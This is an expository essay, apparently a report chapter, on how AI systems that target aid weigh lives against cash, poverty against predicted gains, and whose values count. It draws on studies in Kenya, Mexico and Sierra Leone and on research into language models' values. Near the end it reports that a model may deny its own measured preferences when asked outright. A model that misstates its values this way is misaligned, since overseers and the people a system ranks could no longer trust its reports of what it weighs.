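Many of those who never switched gave moral reasons. One woman in Migori, Kenya, said that life "cannot be valued using cash", and others spoke of a religious duty to protect it. Someone can hold this view and still take the cheaper, riskier boat. She is accepting a small risk to her own life, whereas switching in the survey meant letting a particular number of children die so that other people could have money.

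Not every refusal expresses such a rule. Respondents also commonly argued that a child may grow up to achieve a great deal, which is a reason for a high weight but not an infinite one. The rule also does not seem to be about life as such, since many people preferred cash to saving a 60-year-old and many refused cash in exchange for contraception. Some respondents may think a child's survival and a woman's access to contraception are things a community owes people. They would then refuse to sell either, much as they might refuse to sell a vote, without believing its value is infinite. The near-universal refusals over contraception could also mean that this kind of question encourages people to refuse.

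No finite outcome weight vₖ can express a sincere refusal to make a trade-off, but giving children's lives absolute priority would go further than the respondents did. Their choices involved lives saved for certain, whereas most health programmes change small risks for many people. When IDinsight asked about small risks, people named finite amounts, even for their own children.

A constraint is closer to what people said. The system could maximise W, but fund cash only if it still expected to prevent at least an agreed number of child deaths. Alternatively, it could split the budget in the same proportions as the respondents. Out of $1 million, $380,000 would go to saving children's lives and $80,000 to cash, and the system would spend the remaining $540,000 according to the switchers' own rates. People who refuse to trade would keep their say without controlling everyone else's share. But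 the money might do more good by almost anyone's standards if the planner did not split it.

The reason for the refusals often makes no difference to the decision. If the money that saves a child could double consumption for only eight people, saving the child is the better choice by every average in the 2019 survey. The reason matters when a programme that raises incomes is much better than plain cash. Suppose such a programme could double consumption for 150 people with the money needed to save one young child. It would be the better choice if the child's life counts for 143 doublings, as the payments for a lower risk imply, but not if it counts for 318, as the community choices imply. Those who never switched would reject the programme even if it reached 10,000 people.

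## How much depends on the weight given to the poorest?

Planners who agree on how to trade health against income still have to decide whose gains count most. Suppose a programme can help only one of two households, one that consumes 50 and would gain 20, or one that consumes 100 and would gain 35. If planners want to maximise total consumption, they should help the second household. If they want to maximise total welfare, and welfare is the logarithm of consumption, they should help the poorer one, because it would gain ln(70/50), or 0.34, while the other would gain ln(135/100), or 0.30.

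The choice flips at an inequality aversion η of about 0.83, which lies between adding up gains (η = 0) and log utility (η = 1). A planner with an η of 0.8 and a colleague with an η of 0.9 would therefore help different households, although they would describe their values in much the same words. The choice also depends on the forecast, since log utility would favour the second household too if it would gain 45 instead of 35.

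Novissi's rural phase chose people by predicted poverty, and SAHELI chose them by predicted gain. The two approaches would pick the same people if the poorest also gained the most, and many anti-poverty programmes assume something like this.

### The poorest and the biggest gainers

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, tested the assumption in Siaya County, western Kenya. GiveDirectly gave $1,000, about three-quarters of what a household there spent in a year, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly selected villages. Between 35% and 40% of households qualified. The researchers surveyed 4,749 eligible households, some in villages that got the money and some in villages that did not, before the payments and again 9 to 31 months after their scheduled start.

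The researchers took 16 facts from the first survey of the kind used in a proxy means test, such as household size, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before. One machine-learning model used these facts to predict how much each household would consume per person without the money. Another, a causal forest, predicted how much the money would raise the household's total consumption. A causal forest repeatedly splits households into groups with similar traits and, within each group, compares those that got the money with those that did not. To avoid fitting the models to chance patterns, the researchers divided the households into five parts and made predictions for each part with models trained on the other four. They repeated this with 150 different divisions.

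They then identified the poorest half of the households and the half with the largest predicted gains. Only 26% of the poorest half were also among the biggest gainers, compared with the 50% expected if poverty and gains were unrelated. In dollars adjusted for local prices, people in the poorest half consumed about $503 a year without the transfer, compared with $911 among the biggest gainers. The transfer raised a household's yearly consumption by $247 in the poorest half and by $405 among the biggest gainers.

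Household size was the strongest predictor of both poverty and gains. The biggest gainers had six members on average, and the poorest households had three. The average gain works out at roughly $83 per person in the poorest half and $67 among the biggest gainers, whose households gained more in total because they had twice as many people. Haushofer and colleagues give every person equal weight, so the household's total is the right figure when the programme spends $1,000 on each household regardless of size. A programme that paid per person might face a much milder trade-off.

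In the poorest half, 36% of respondents were widows, compared with 12% of the biggest gainers. The biggest gainers were more likely both to have taken out a loan and to have been refused one, which suggests that some had uses for money that lenders would not finance.

The finding depends on the statistical method. With ordinary regression, 59% of the poorest half would have seemed to be among the biggest gainers, and a ministry might have concluded that it faced no hard choice. Regression also predicted a gain of $815 for the households it rated the best to help, but their actual gain was $346.

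The answer also depends on how much more the biggest gainers gain than the poorest, which the researchers could not measure precisely. In a draft of the study, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) gave a 95% confidence interval for the difference in consumption gains of $268 in favour of the biggest gainers to $31 in favour of the poorest. In a separate test, they found strong evidence that consumption gains vary between households, but the differences in assets and income could easily have been chance. A trade-off in consumption is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

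### Where the choice flips

A planner choosing between the poorest half and the biggest gainers would choose the poorest if a dollar for a person on $503 counted at least 1.6 times (405/247) as much as a dollar for a person on $911. Under log utility it counts 1.8 times (911/503) as much, so on these averages the planner would narrowly favour the poorest half. With a slightly lower η, the planner would favour the biggest gainers.

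A real planner can help some households from each group. The researchers worked out which half of the households a planner should help if a dollar has the weight e^(−αc), where c is a person's consumption and α sets how fast the weight falls as consumption rises. When α is 0, every dollar has the same weight, so the planner just adds up gains. The second column of the table shows what each α means for a comparison between the average person in one group and the average person in the other.

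| α | Weight of a dollar at $503 relative to $911 | Share of the poorest half helped | Share of the biggest gainers helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | about 450 | 96% | 29% |

The best list switches from favouring the biggest gainers to favouring the poorest at an α somewhere between 0.001 and 0.0075. Most real arguments about inequality probably fall within that range. For example, an η of 2 makes a dollar count 3.3 times as much for the poorer person.

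The researchers also tried the η rule directly. At an η of 1, the best list included 43% of the poorest half and 78% of the biggest gainers, and even at an η of 4 it included only 64% of the poorest half. However, they had first added the same amount to everyone's consumption figure, because the rule does not work with negative values and their model predicted a few. This shrinks the proportional gap between rich and poor, so the rule favors the biggest gainers more than it normally would at the same η.

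The researchers take an α of about 0.001 from a Nairobi laboratory experiment on how people choose between money sooner and money later, and treat it as a measure of how much people dislike risk. They acknowledge that a society may dislike inequality more than its members dislike risk. At that α, the best list includes a little over half of the poorest and about two-thirds of the biggest gainers, so neither Novissi's approach nor SAHELI's would be right for this programme.

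The 2022 draft put the conclusion much more strongly than the published paper, so citing the draft overstates what the researchers now claim. The draft's abstract said that helping only the most deprived was generally unattractive "even when the social planner's preferences are highly redistributive", which the published abstract changed to "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive". At an α of 0.0075, the draft's best list included 35% of the poorest half, while the published one includes 91%. In the draft, a planner would switch from the biggest gainers to the poorest half at an α of 0.012, but a rough calculation from the two groups' averages puts the switch at about 0.0012, a tenth of that.

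Calling a weighting "extremely redistributive" is a judgement. The phrase is a fair description of a weight of 21, but many people would not call a weight of 3 extreme, and even at 3 the best list would probably lean towards the poorest.

### Being passed over twice

Programmes usually choose their recipients again every few years, but a planner with mild inequality aversion may leave out the same poor households each time. In a simulated second round with mild aversion (an α of 0.001), only 11% of the poor households that missed out the first time got the money, because the traits that predicted a small gain had hardly changed. With an α of 0.015, far fewer poor households missed out the first time, and 97% of those that did got the money in the second round.

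A bigger budget would ease the dilemma. Sahoo, Blumenstock, Niehaus and colleagues estimate that targeted transfers could nearly end extreme poverty worldwide for about 0.3% of global GDP. Their objective is to lift people above a line of $2.15 a day, so it gives no weight to gains for households already above that line, however large.

Haushofer and colleagues also applied the weights that Indonesian villagers seem to use to households in Kenya. They estimated the weights that best explained the rankings from Indonesian village meetings, where residents had placed widows' households lower than their consumption suggested. Widows got 47% to 60% more weight than other people with the same consumption, and households with children got 17% to 29% more. The implied α was only about 0.0004. With that α and the extra weight for widows, the best list in Kenya would include 50% of the poorest half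 and 69% of the biggest gainers.

These villagers seem to have cared less about gaps in consumption than many economists do, and more about widowhood. But α could also be low because villagers cannot see exactly what their neighbours consume. If they cared a great deal about consumption but guessed it badly, their rankings would still have followed it only loosely.

### Skipped meals

Hunger is a partial exception to the trade-off. The researchers built an index from questions about skipped meals and going to bed hungry, then divided the households again by their scores. The index improved by 0.14 points in the poorest half and 0.12 among the biggest gainers, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes sense, since people who eat too little are likely to spend extra money on food.

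The researchers reply that such an index works like a measure per person, because a family of eight does not skip meals on more days than a family of three. They found that the value of all the food a household consumed rose by $73 a year in the poorest half and $131 among the biggest gainers. Their point is sound if the aim is to improve as many people's diets as possible for $1,000. A planner who wants to guarantee that nobody goes hungry has less reason to accept it, because extra food for a large family that already eats enough does not reduce hunger.

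### Reasons for caution

The study covers one large, one-off grant in one part of Kenya, where nearly everyone owns some land, and follows people for about two years. The researchers say the pattern could differ for credit or health insurance, or in places with sharper social divisions. They also warn that helping the biggest gainers could deepen existing inequality. A widow may gain less from cash because she has no other adult to work with her or because traders treat her badly. An AI system that ranks people by predicted gain would then rank her lower because of these disadvantages. The researchers suggest that such households may need longer or different help, and that one programme could serve the biggest gainers and another the poorest.

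Neighbours also gain from these transfers, because recipients spend the money locally. The researchers found no reliable sign that some kinds of household benefit more than others from their neighbours' transfers. They argue that recipients who gain more also spend more, which would strengthen the case for choosing those who gain most. That is plausible, but they could not test it, and they say a proper test would need an impractically large experiment.

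Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, co-founded GiveDirectly, was its president from 2012 to 2017 and still sat on its board when the draft came out. The team registered its analysis plan before estimating the effects, which limits how much anyone could steer the results. It departed from the plan by choosing the 16 predictors by hand, but a list chosen by machine gave similar results.

### Working backwards from a list

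The Kenyan study starts with a planner's values and works out whom to help. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) instead starts with a list that a government had already drawn up and works out which values would explain it.

Their example is PROGRESA, a programme that Mexico's government launched in 1997. It paid poor households about $20 a month on condition that they went to the doctor and sent their children to school. Within poor communities, officials ranked households with a poverty score based on traits such as income, housing, occupation and indigenous language. Being high on the list could mean that a household would benefit a lot, or that its benefits counted for more. The model separates the two:

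Sᵢ = μᵢ × (Δconsumptionᵢ + λ₁ × Δschoolingᵢ + λ₂ × Δhealthᵢ + C)

Sᵢ is the value of enrolling household i, and each Δ is the change the programme would cause. The welfare weight μᵢ depends on the household's income, its size, and the age, schooling and indigenous status of its head. The outcome weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much schooling and health count relative to the logarithm of consumption. C is the value of enrolling a household even if nothing measurable changes. The model assumes that the government ranked households by Sᵢ, with random errors.

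Mexico's government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join the program in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues first compared the two groups using causal forests, as the Kenyan study did, to predict how the program would change each household's consumption, missed school days and children's sick days. They used 6,642 households with both a child aged five or under and a child aged 6 to 16.

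The second step is to find the weights. For any set of weights, the model gives the probability that each household would come out ahead of all those below it on the official list. A computer searches for the weights that maximize the product of these probabilities. For example, if only one outcome matters and the list ranks an indigenous household that would gain 10 units equally with a non-indigenous household that would gain 9, each unit of the indigenous household's gain must count for 0.9 times as much as a unit of the other's.

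In PROGRESA, indigenous households had 47% higher priority than otherwise similar households. But the programme raised their consumption so much more than that of similar households that the ranking was consistent with giving them a welfare weight 11.7% lower. With equal weights, they would have ranked even higher.

Perhaps nobody in the Mexican government intended this. Officials built the score to find poor households, not to predict who would gain, and the trial had not yet produced its results. The 11.7% is inferred from the list and from gains that became known only later, so it is poor evidence of prejudice. When the government adopted a new score in 2003, the implied weight for indigenous households was about the same as for everyone else.

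The implied weight also depends on the unit used to measure gains. Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption gains in logarithms. If indigenous households consumed less to begin with, measuring their gains in pesos would make the gains look smaller and the implied weight higher. Someone who rejects log utility could therefore judge the fairness of the same list differently.

### What other values would have done

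After estimating the gains, the researchers could redraw the list under other values. The table shows how much priority indigenous households would have had compared with similar households, where 1 means no difference. The last three rows keep the original welfare weights, but each counts only one outcome.

| Values behind the list | Priority of indigenous households | Income group favoured |
|---|---|---|
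| Actual list | 1.5 | Poorer |
| Mexican residents' stated values | 1.2 | Much poorer |
| Equal welfare weights | 4.2 | Slightly poorer |
| Only schooling counts | 0.6 | Richer |
| Only child health counts | 1.7 | Poorer |
| Only consumption counts | 5.8 | Poorer |

The choice of outcome also affects who gets priority. An education ministry that aimed only to raise attendance would have favoured richer households and ranked indigenous ones lower, even if nobody there held a view about either group. Treating everyone equally would also have differed from putting the poorest first. Equal welfare weights would have helped indigenous households a great deal and raised average consumption by about 2%, but given less priority to large families and the poor.

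The residents' values come from a 2021 online survey of 315 people in Mexico. Respondents divided money between pairs of imaginary households that differed in one trait, and chose between money and better health or schooling for children. Their answers implied a weight for indigenous households about 6% lower than for others, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from equal weight. They gave somewhat more weight to low income than the official list did.

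Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the residents' welfare weights were similar to the programme's. This is true of most of the weights, but partly because the margins of error are wide enough to hide large differences. The two sets of values clearly differed over health. Respondents thought that sparing a child a sick day was worth 34% of a day's consumption, while the official list was consistent with a value of at most 2%. The comparison is also weakened by who the respondents were. They were computer users answering more than 20 years after the programme began, rather than the villagers whose places on the list were at stake.

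The method treats any outcome the analyst leaves out as worthless, so if officials valued women's control over money and the analyst omitted it, the model would attribute that preference to something else. Similarly, if officials favoured a trait missing from the data, the model would attribute this to a related trait. The method also requires a large trial that includes people who would not normally qualify, to measure what they would gain, and few programmes have one. The estimates can also be very rough, as with C, whose margin of error is several times its size.

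### Agreeing on the list

A programme's stated priorities can conflict with the weights implied by its choice of recipients, as they did for indigenous households in Mexico. The programme favoured these households in its selection, but comparing the list of recipients with how much households gained implies that it gave less weight to each unit of benefit they received. A ministry that says "we prioritise indigenous families" should therefore specify whether it means more places on the list or more weight for each unit of benefit.

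People can also agree on a list for different reasons. Suppose two officials both want indigenous households to come first. One thinks the money helps them most, and the other thinks the state owes them for past wrongs. The officials can work together for years, until a trial finds that indigenous households gain no more from the money than anyone else. The first official then wants to move them down the list, while the second sees no reason to change it.

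An AI system could settle this disagreement without either official noticing. If engineers build the system to maximise gains and retrain it each year on new data, it will rank indigenous households lower as soon as their predicted gains fall. That follows the first official's values, even though the second approved the same system when it ranked those households at the top. People who share an η of 1 may also disagree about which of the two households at the start of this section to help, because one expects the richer household to gain 35 and the other expects 45. A trial would do more to resolve their disagreement than a debate about equality.

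Officials can separate these cases before anyone builds the system by saying whether they would still put a group first if its members gained no more than others, and how much total gain they would give up to do so. In Siaya, choosing the poorest half over the biggest gainers would have meant giving up about $158 of extra consumption a year for each household helped. Someone who wants widows to come first may well accept that loss, but the system needs an answer before it ranks anyone.

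## Who can speak for a community?

People in Siaya might well want widows to come first, but an engineer cannot ask the whole county. She can call a village meeting, visit a chief, write to the county government, phone a non-profit or ask the project's funder, and she may get five different answers. Anyone who wants an AI system to follow a community's values has to decide which answer counts.

### Residents and their leaders

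A meeting of residents has the simplest claim to speak for a community, since the people in the room will live with the result. But many residents aren't in the room. Mansuri and Rao (2013), in *Localizing Development*, reviewed almost 500 studies of participation and decentralisation for the World Bank, which had put about $85 billion into local participation over the previous decade. People who took part in civic activities tended to be richer, better educated, male, of higher social status and better connected than those who did not. This may partly be because poor labourers are less able to afford the loss of a day's work. Still, decisions about resources typically followed the preferences of elite groups.

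Residents who do attend may not say what they think. In the few studies that measured it, facilitators strongly influenced the preferences people stated, and residents often said what they thought the facilitators wanted to hear. People were also more satisfied with decisions they had taken part in, even when taking part had not changed the outcome. That satisfaction is a real benefit of meetings, but residents may be satisfied with a decision without having got what they wanted.

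The way people vote matters too. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov compared open meetings with secret ballots in 250 Afghan villages and found that elites influenced the choice of projects more in the meetings than in the ballots.

Local leaders can claim to know the households, and they will still be there when the project ends. Malawi's chiefs used such knowledge when they sent food aid to families hit by drought. But there is a risk of elite capture, in which powerful people take benefits meant for others. In southern India, Timothy Besley, Rohini Pande and Vijayendra Rao found that village politicians' households were more likely than similar households to hold the cards that entitle poor families to subsidies.

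Villagers' respect for a leader is poor evidence that he represents them. Chiefs in Sierra Leone must come from ruling families that the British colonial government recognised. Daron Acemoglu, Tristan Reed and James Robinson found in 2014 that chiefdoms with fewer such families, where chiefs face less competition, had less education and worse child health. Yet people there had great respect for the chief's authority. If an engineer asked them whether the chief could speak for them, they would probably say yes.

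### Eleven years in Sierra Leone

Donors have tried to involve more people in village decisions through community-driven development, which gives communities grants and lets residents choose and manage the projects. Facilitators usually press communities to include marginalised groups. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) reports on the longest randomised test of this approach, which followed 236 poor rural communities in Sierra Leone for 11 years.

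Half of the communities, chosen at random, joined a government programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio) in 2005. By 2009 each had received about $5,000, or roughly $100 per household, and about six months of a facilitator's time. Each set up a village development committee that had to include women and young men. The communities spent the money on things like latrines, floors for drying crops and training in trades. Some later got smaller grants for young people.

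The table gives the programme's effects in standard deviations, so 0.2 means a fifth of the typical spread between communities.

| Outcome | Effect in 2009 | Effect in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, project management and local trade | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Local institutions overall | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Inclusion of marginalised groups | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The infrastructure lasted well. In 2016 the average GoBifo community had 3.5 of 12 standard facilities in working order, compared with 2.5 elsewhere. The overall effect on institutions was statistically significant by then but small, and the effect on inclusion could easily have been due to chance. Women and young men sat on the committees because the rules required it, but villages showed no clear sign of including them more in other decisions.

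Supporters of such programmes had argued that institutions change slowly and that the 2009 survey came too early. The 2016 results give this argument only weak support. On the measures the researchers collected the same way both times, the effect on institutions was 0.09 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2016.

Much of the 2016 information came from discussions with local leaders, who may be poor judges of whether women are heard. But the researchers also observed communities directly. They invited each one to nominate five people to write a proposal for a $2,500 grant, then recorded, without intervening, how women and young people took part and how much leaders influenced the choice. On these measures taken together, GoBifo communities did no better than the others.

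The study cannot show that participation produced the lasting facilities, because the comparison communities got no money. A ministry that spent $5,000 per village without consulting anyone might have built just as much. A similar programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo had even weaker results after eight years, with some lasting infrastructure but no detectable effect on inclusion, institutions or economic welfare.

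Before analysing the 2016 data, Casey and colleagues asked 126 experts to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected an effect on institutions of about 0.25, almost four times the actual effect. Of the 23 academics, 11 predicted exactly zero. Policymakers in rich countries were roughly right on average. The people closest to a programme may know it best, but they also have reasons to hope it worked.

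### What makes capture likely

The mixed results of studies on elite capture are compatible if capture depends on what leaders stand to gain and who can stop them. The Indonesian experiment found no sign of it when villagers shared out $3 payments. In Niger, however, some committee members tried to benefit themselves, and in Malawi, chiefs' relatives were more likely to get food aid.

Mansuri and Rao found worse results in unequal communities, especially where a few people held most of the economic, political and social power. Capture also tended to be greater in places that were poor, remote or less literate, or that had large gaps between castes, races or sexes. Large sums made exclusion more likely because they attracted the attention of better-off residents.

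The rules of a programme can exclude people even if no leader cheats. Donors often ask villagers to pay part of a project's cost as a sign of commitment, but this tends to shut out the poorest. Competitive applications can shut out the weakest communities. For example, a funder that invited villages to bid for a farming chatbot would probably hear from those with a schoolteacher who writes good proposals.

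Local control seems to work best when higher authorities supervise it and residents can put pressure on their leaders. In the few studies that compared the two, infrastructure built under community management was of better quality than similar government projects. But the agencies behind those community projects had supervised construction closely and budgeted for maintenance. Elections gave residents a clearer way to punish bad leaders than informal discussion did. Villages seem to need a competent state to govern themselves well, so local control probably can't substitute for a weak one.

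### Governments, non-profits and funders

An elected government can claim to speak for everyone, including people who never attend meetings. It has to weigh one district's clinic against another's road, and voters can remove it. Donors accepted much of this argument in the 2005 Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, whose first principle is country ownership, meaning that recipient countries lead their own development policies and donors support them. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, argue that consultations run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. On their view, asking 200 farmers about water rights would not give a technology company the authority to settle the matter.

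The principle fails badly when a government refuses to recognise some of its people. In Myanmar's 2014 census, officials would not let the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine state, register under that name. The census missed about 1.1 million people there, most of them Rohingya. An AI system that used the count to place clinics would treat many Rohingya villages as almost empty. A donor who deferred to the government on where those clinics go would help exclude the Rohingya.

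Defenders of country ownership can reply that ownership belongs to the country's people, and that a 2008 agreement in Accra extended it to parliaments and citizens' groups. This reply works only where such groups can operate. A stronger argument is that a government's authority comes from representing people, so it has little authority to speak for those it denies citizenship. A donor could then insist on a guaranteed minimum for them or refuse to fund the system.

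But a donor who may overrule a government whenever a minority does badly has a great deal of power, and might use it simply because it disagrees with the government. It seems reasonable to ask whether the minority could take part at all. The Rohingya, for example, can complain that nobody counted them, as well as about the result. Landless labourers who vote in a fair election and lose can complain only about the result, and a guaranteed minimum may address that.

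Non-profits often reach people whom officials ignore, and they may know users' daily problems better than anyone else in the project. But nobody elects them, and many depend on outside money. Mansuri and Rao class non-profits that rely largely on donors or governments with outside efforts to create participation, rather than with groups that citizens organise for themselves. The groups consulted for Samiksha themselves warned that they could not speak for users.

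Funders can claim responsibility for spending the money well. They can also compare needs across districts and protect people whom a local majority would abandon. But recipients can't vote a foundation out, and funders may not look closely at the places they pay for. Mansuri and Rao found that World Bank project documents for very different places were strikingly similar, with passages copied from one to another. Only 40% of the documents treated monitoring as an essential part of the design. Both researchers worked for the Bank, which makes their criticism more credible.

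Current AI projects mostly get their goals from governments, charities or researchers, as Novissi, SAHELI, FarmerChat and Samiksha did. Recipients do not seem to have chosen the goals of any of these four.

### Two identical phones

Even an organisation that asks the right people can get a misleading answer if those people know what the organisation has built. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 450 men in Bangalore, India. An interviewer showed each man a short music video on two phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She said that one phone used her new video player. In the first experiment, the phones and videos were identical.

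| Men asked (50 in each row) | Preferred her video | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Rickshaw drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| University students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| University students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Overall, the men were 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's video as the other one. Drivers with a foreign interviewer were 5 times as likely to prefer it.

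The researchers then made one video visibly worse, with a blurrier picture and half as many frames per second. When the interviewer claimed neither phone, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse video and 38 preferred the better one. When the local interviewer said that the worse video was playing on her new player, 18 preferred it. When the foreign interviewer said this, 27 preferred it and 19 preferred the better one. The gap between 27 and 19 could be chance, but a foreign researcher could not have told from those answers that her product was worse.

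Politeness may explain some of this, but many of the men seemed to believe what they said. One student praised the better "frame rate" of one video, although the two videos were identical. A detailed and thoughtful answer therefore does not prove that the interviewer has avoided the problem.

The experiment has limits. Interviews lasted two or three minutes and nothing was at stake. A farmer who had lost a crop after following a chatbot's advice would probably be more critical. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women. The researchers could not tell whether the drivers reacted to the foreigner's status or to the translator. In some places people distrust strangers, which could bias answers in the opposite direction.

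Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from any product and to ask for facts instead of opinions. For example, asking a farmer what she planted after using FarmerChat is safer than asking whether she liked it. Asking for facts is harder when the question is what the system should aim for, because facts about her harvest can't answer that. Someone with no stake in the system could instead describe several possible goals to her without saying which one the builders favour.

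### Unpaid, late or for show

People can also take part without having any influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They point out that huge numbers of people already take part in machine learning as unpaid workers, often without knowing it, for instance when they label photos to prove to a website that they are human. Others attend a workshop or two, but the designers may ignore what they say. In international development, agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their plans.

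Sloane and colleagues contrast both with long partnerships based on mutual benefit. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises these as partnerships in which communities help decide whether and how to build a model.

How much influence people have often depends on when they are brought in. Birhane and colleagues discuss a set of workshop activities for documenting datasets, in which participants get fixed roles and tasks. The participants may well improve the data, but they have little chance to question what the data are for. Better documentation could even improve the accuracy of a system that targets refugees.

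A more hopeful example is Masakhane, an online community of over 400 people from more than 20 countries who work on machine translation for African languages. Members voted on meeting agendas, took part in every stage from collecting text to building models, and could object to or veto decisions in forums. The project covered 39 African languages. Even so, a company could use the results in a commercial product without giving the speakers anything.

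In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to give the recordings to companies. They insisted that Māori people build any resulting technology and benefit directly from it.

Both groups organised themselves, whereas the World Bank review and the Sierra Leone study examined participation that governments and donors had tried to create. The disappointing results may therefore have little relevance to movements like Masakhane. But people who organise themselves are self-selected, and volunteers who can build translation models are unlikely to be typical speakers of their languages.

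Defenders of participation reply that these failures are reasons to do it better, since the alternative is for developers to decide alone. *Participatory AI* (2025) makes this argument and proposes new principles for making AI answerable to the communities it affects. Birhane and colleagues add that benefits such as confidence and shared knowledge come slowly and are hard to measure, and a simple cost-benefit analysis would indeed miss much of this. But the Sierra Leone researchers looked for such changes with 61 measures of local institutions and found only small ones, so a project that claims large unmeasured benefits should have to explain why.

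### Choosing and protecting the speakers

Random selection stops leaders from picking the participants. In 2014 researchers gathered random samples of residents in two Ugandan districts to discuss local policy, and James Fishkin and colleagues concluded that the results compared well with similar exercises in richer countries. Small panels are more likely to leave out a minority entirely. If a minority makes up a tenth of a village, a random panel of 12 has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of including none of its members.

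Reserved seats solve that problem, and there is good evidence for them from Indian village councils. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found that councils whose top post was reserved for a woman invested more in drinking water, which women requested more often than men. Mansuri and Rao report that women who had held reserved seats were more likely to run for open ones later. But they found almost no evidence on whether such rules work in community-driven projects, and GoBifo's results are not encouraging. A council seat comes with public money and lasting legal authority, while a project committee may disappear when the grant runs out.

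A seat also does little for someone who is afraid to contradict her landlord. Separate meetings would let women, landless labourers or a minority caste agree on their priorities before the general meeting. Publishing each group's list would show when the final decision ignored a group's priorities. Combining the lists would still require a rule.

Sloane and colleagues want people to be able to give consent, opt out and receive pay for their work. Pay matters most to those who would lose a day's wages. It might also make them eager to please whoever is paying, but the Bangalore drivers favoured the interviewer's worse video even after the researchers had stopped offering compensation. Paying participants through an independent body would reduce that risk.

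A veto is the strongest safeguard, but it can protect the wrong people. If East's council could veto any system, its landowners could block a programme that helps labourers. It would be safer to give people a veto over what a system does to them, such as using their recordings or moving them off their land, than over what it does for their neighbours.

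## What general-purpose AI models do when nobody sets the values

Many development projects now build on a general-purpose language model, whose training determines any values the project leaves unspecified. For example, a farming chatbot will recommend a maize variety even if nobody has told it how to weigh income against safety from drought. A village can veto these value judgments only if it can see them.

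### Text, raters and rules

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and it picks up the outlook of the people who wrote it. The investor Tunguz (2026) notes that Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often train on, is 46% English. Web text also leaves out people with little or no internet access, who make up about 37% of the world's population according to *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025).

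Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long extracts from The Economist, describes Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie rates God as extremely important and calls itself a proud citizen of Great Britain. The post also covers research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. Switching a chatbot into the local language can therefore introduce the local government's values rather than those of the people who speak the language.

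Models are then trained on paid raters' comparisons of answers, and the raters have an outlook too. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which found 75% of its workers in the United States and 16% in India. Those figures are old, and the big companies now recruit elsewhere too. But in 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that this kind of training had moved models' answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

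Finally, developers write rules for their models. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Tunguz calls a liberal document by construction. Choices at this late stage seem to matter a lot. On a scale from traditional to secular values, R1 and V4 Flash, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are at opposite ends, while R1 is almost identical to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tunguz attributes the gap between the two DeepSeek models to different choices late in training, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot see enough of the training to check.

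### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

These influences can produce trade-offs that no developer would defend. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and made them choose A or B. They asked each question in both orders, and used the share of times a model chose each outcome to estimate a utility for it. A separate test compared saving different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country they fitted the curve

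U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. Suppose the curve for American lives is ln(N) and the curve for Japanese lives is ln(N) + 2.3. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do 10 American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. That is roughly the exchange rate the researchers found for GPT-4o. Nigerian lives came first in its ranking, followed by Pakistani and Indian ones, and American lives came last.

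The order will surprise anyone who expects an American model to favour Americans. It would also be a poor basis for aid. The formula for W already includes two reasons a planner might give priority to Nigerians, their greater poverty and the low cost of saving lives there with malaria nets. Giving more weight to the life itself would count those reasons twice. The curve also implies that going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so a system that used it would badly undervalue large health programmes.

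Critics doubt that GPT-4o has any such ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked it to compare lives in the same countries. It again favoured some countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral option. When another critic reworded the original question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the original researchers has also said that letting models reason before they choose brings the exchange rates much closer to one for one. However, a 2025 test of newer models using a similar method found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued lives about equally across race and sex.

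The criticism is a strong reason to doubt that GPT-4o has a fixed ranking of nationalities, but the ranking could still do harm. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright. An AI system that divides a budget also has to make forced choices, because it cannot answer "no preference" when only one district can have the clinic.

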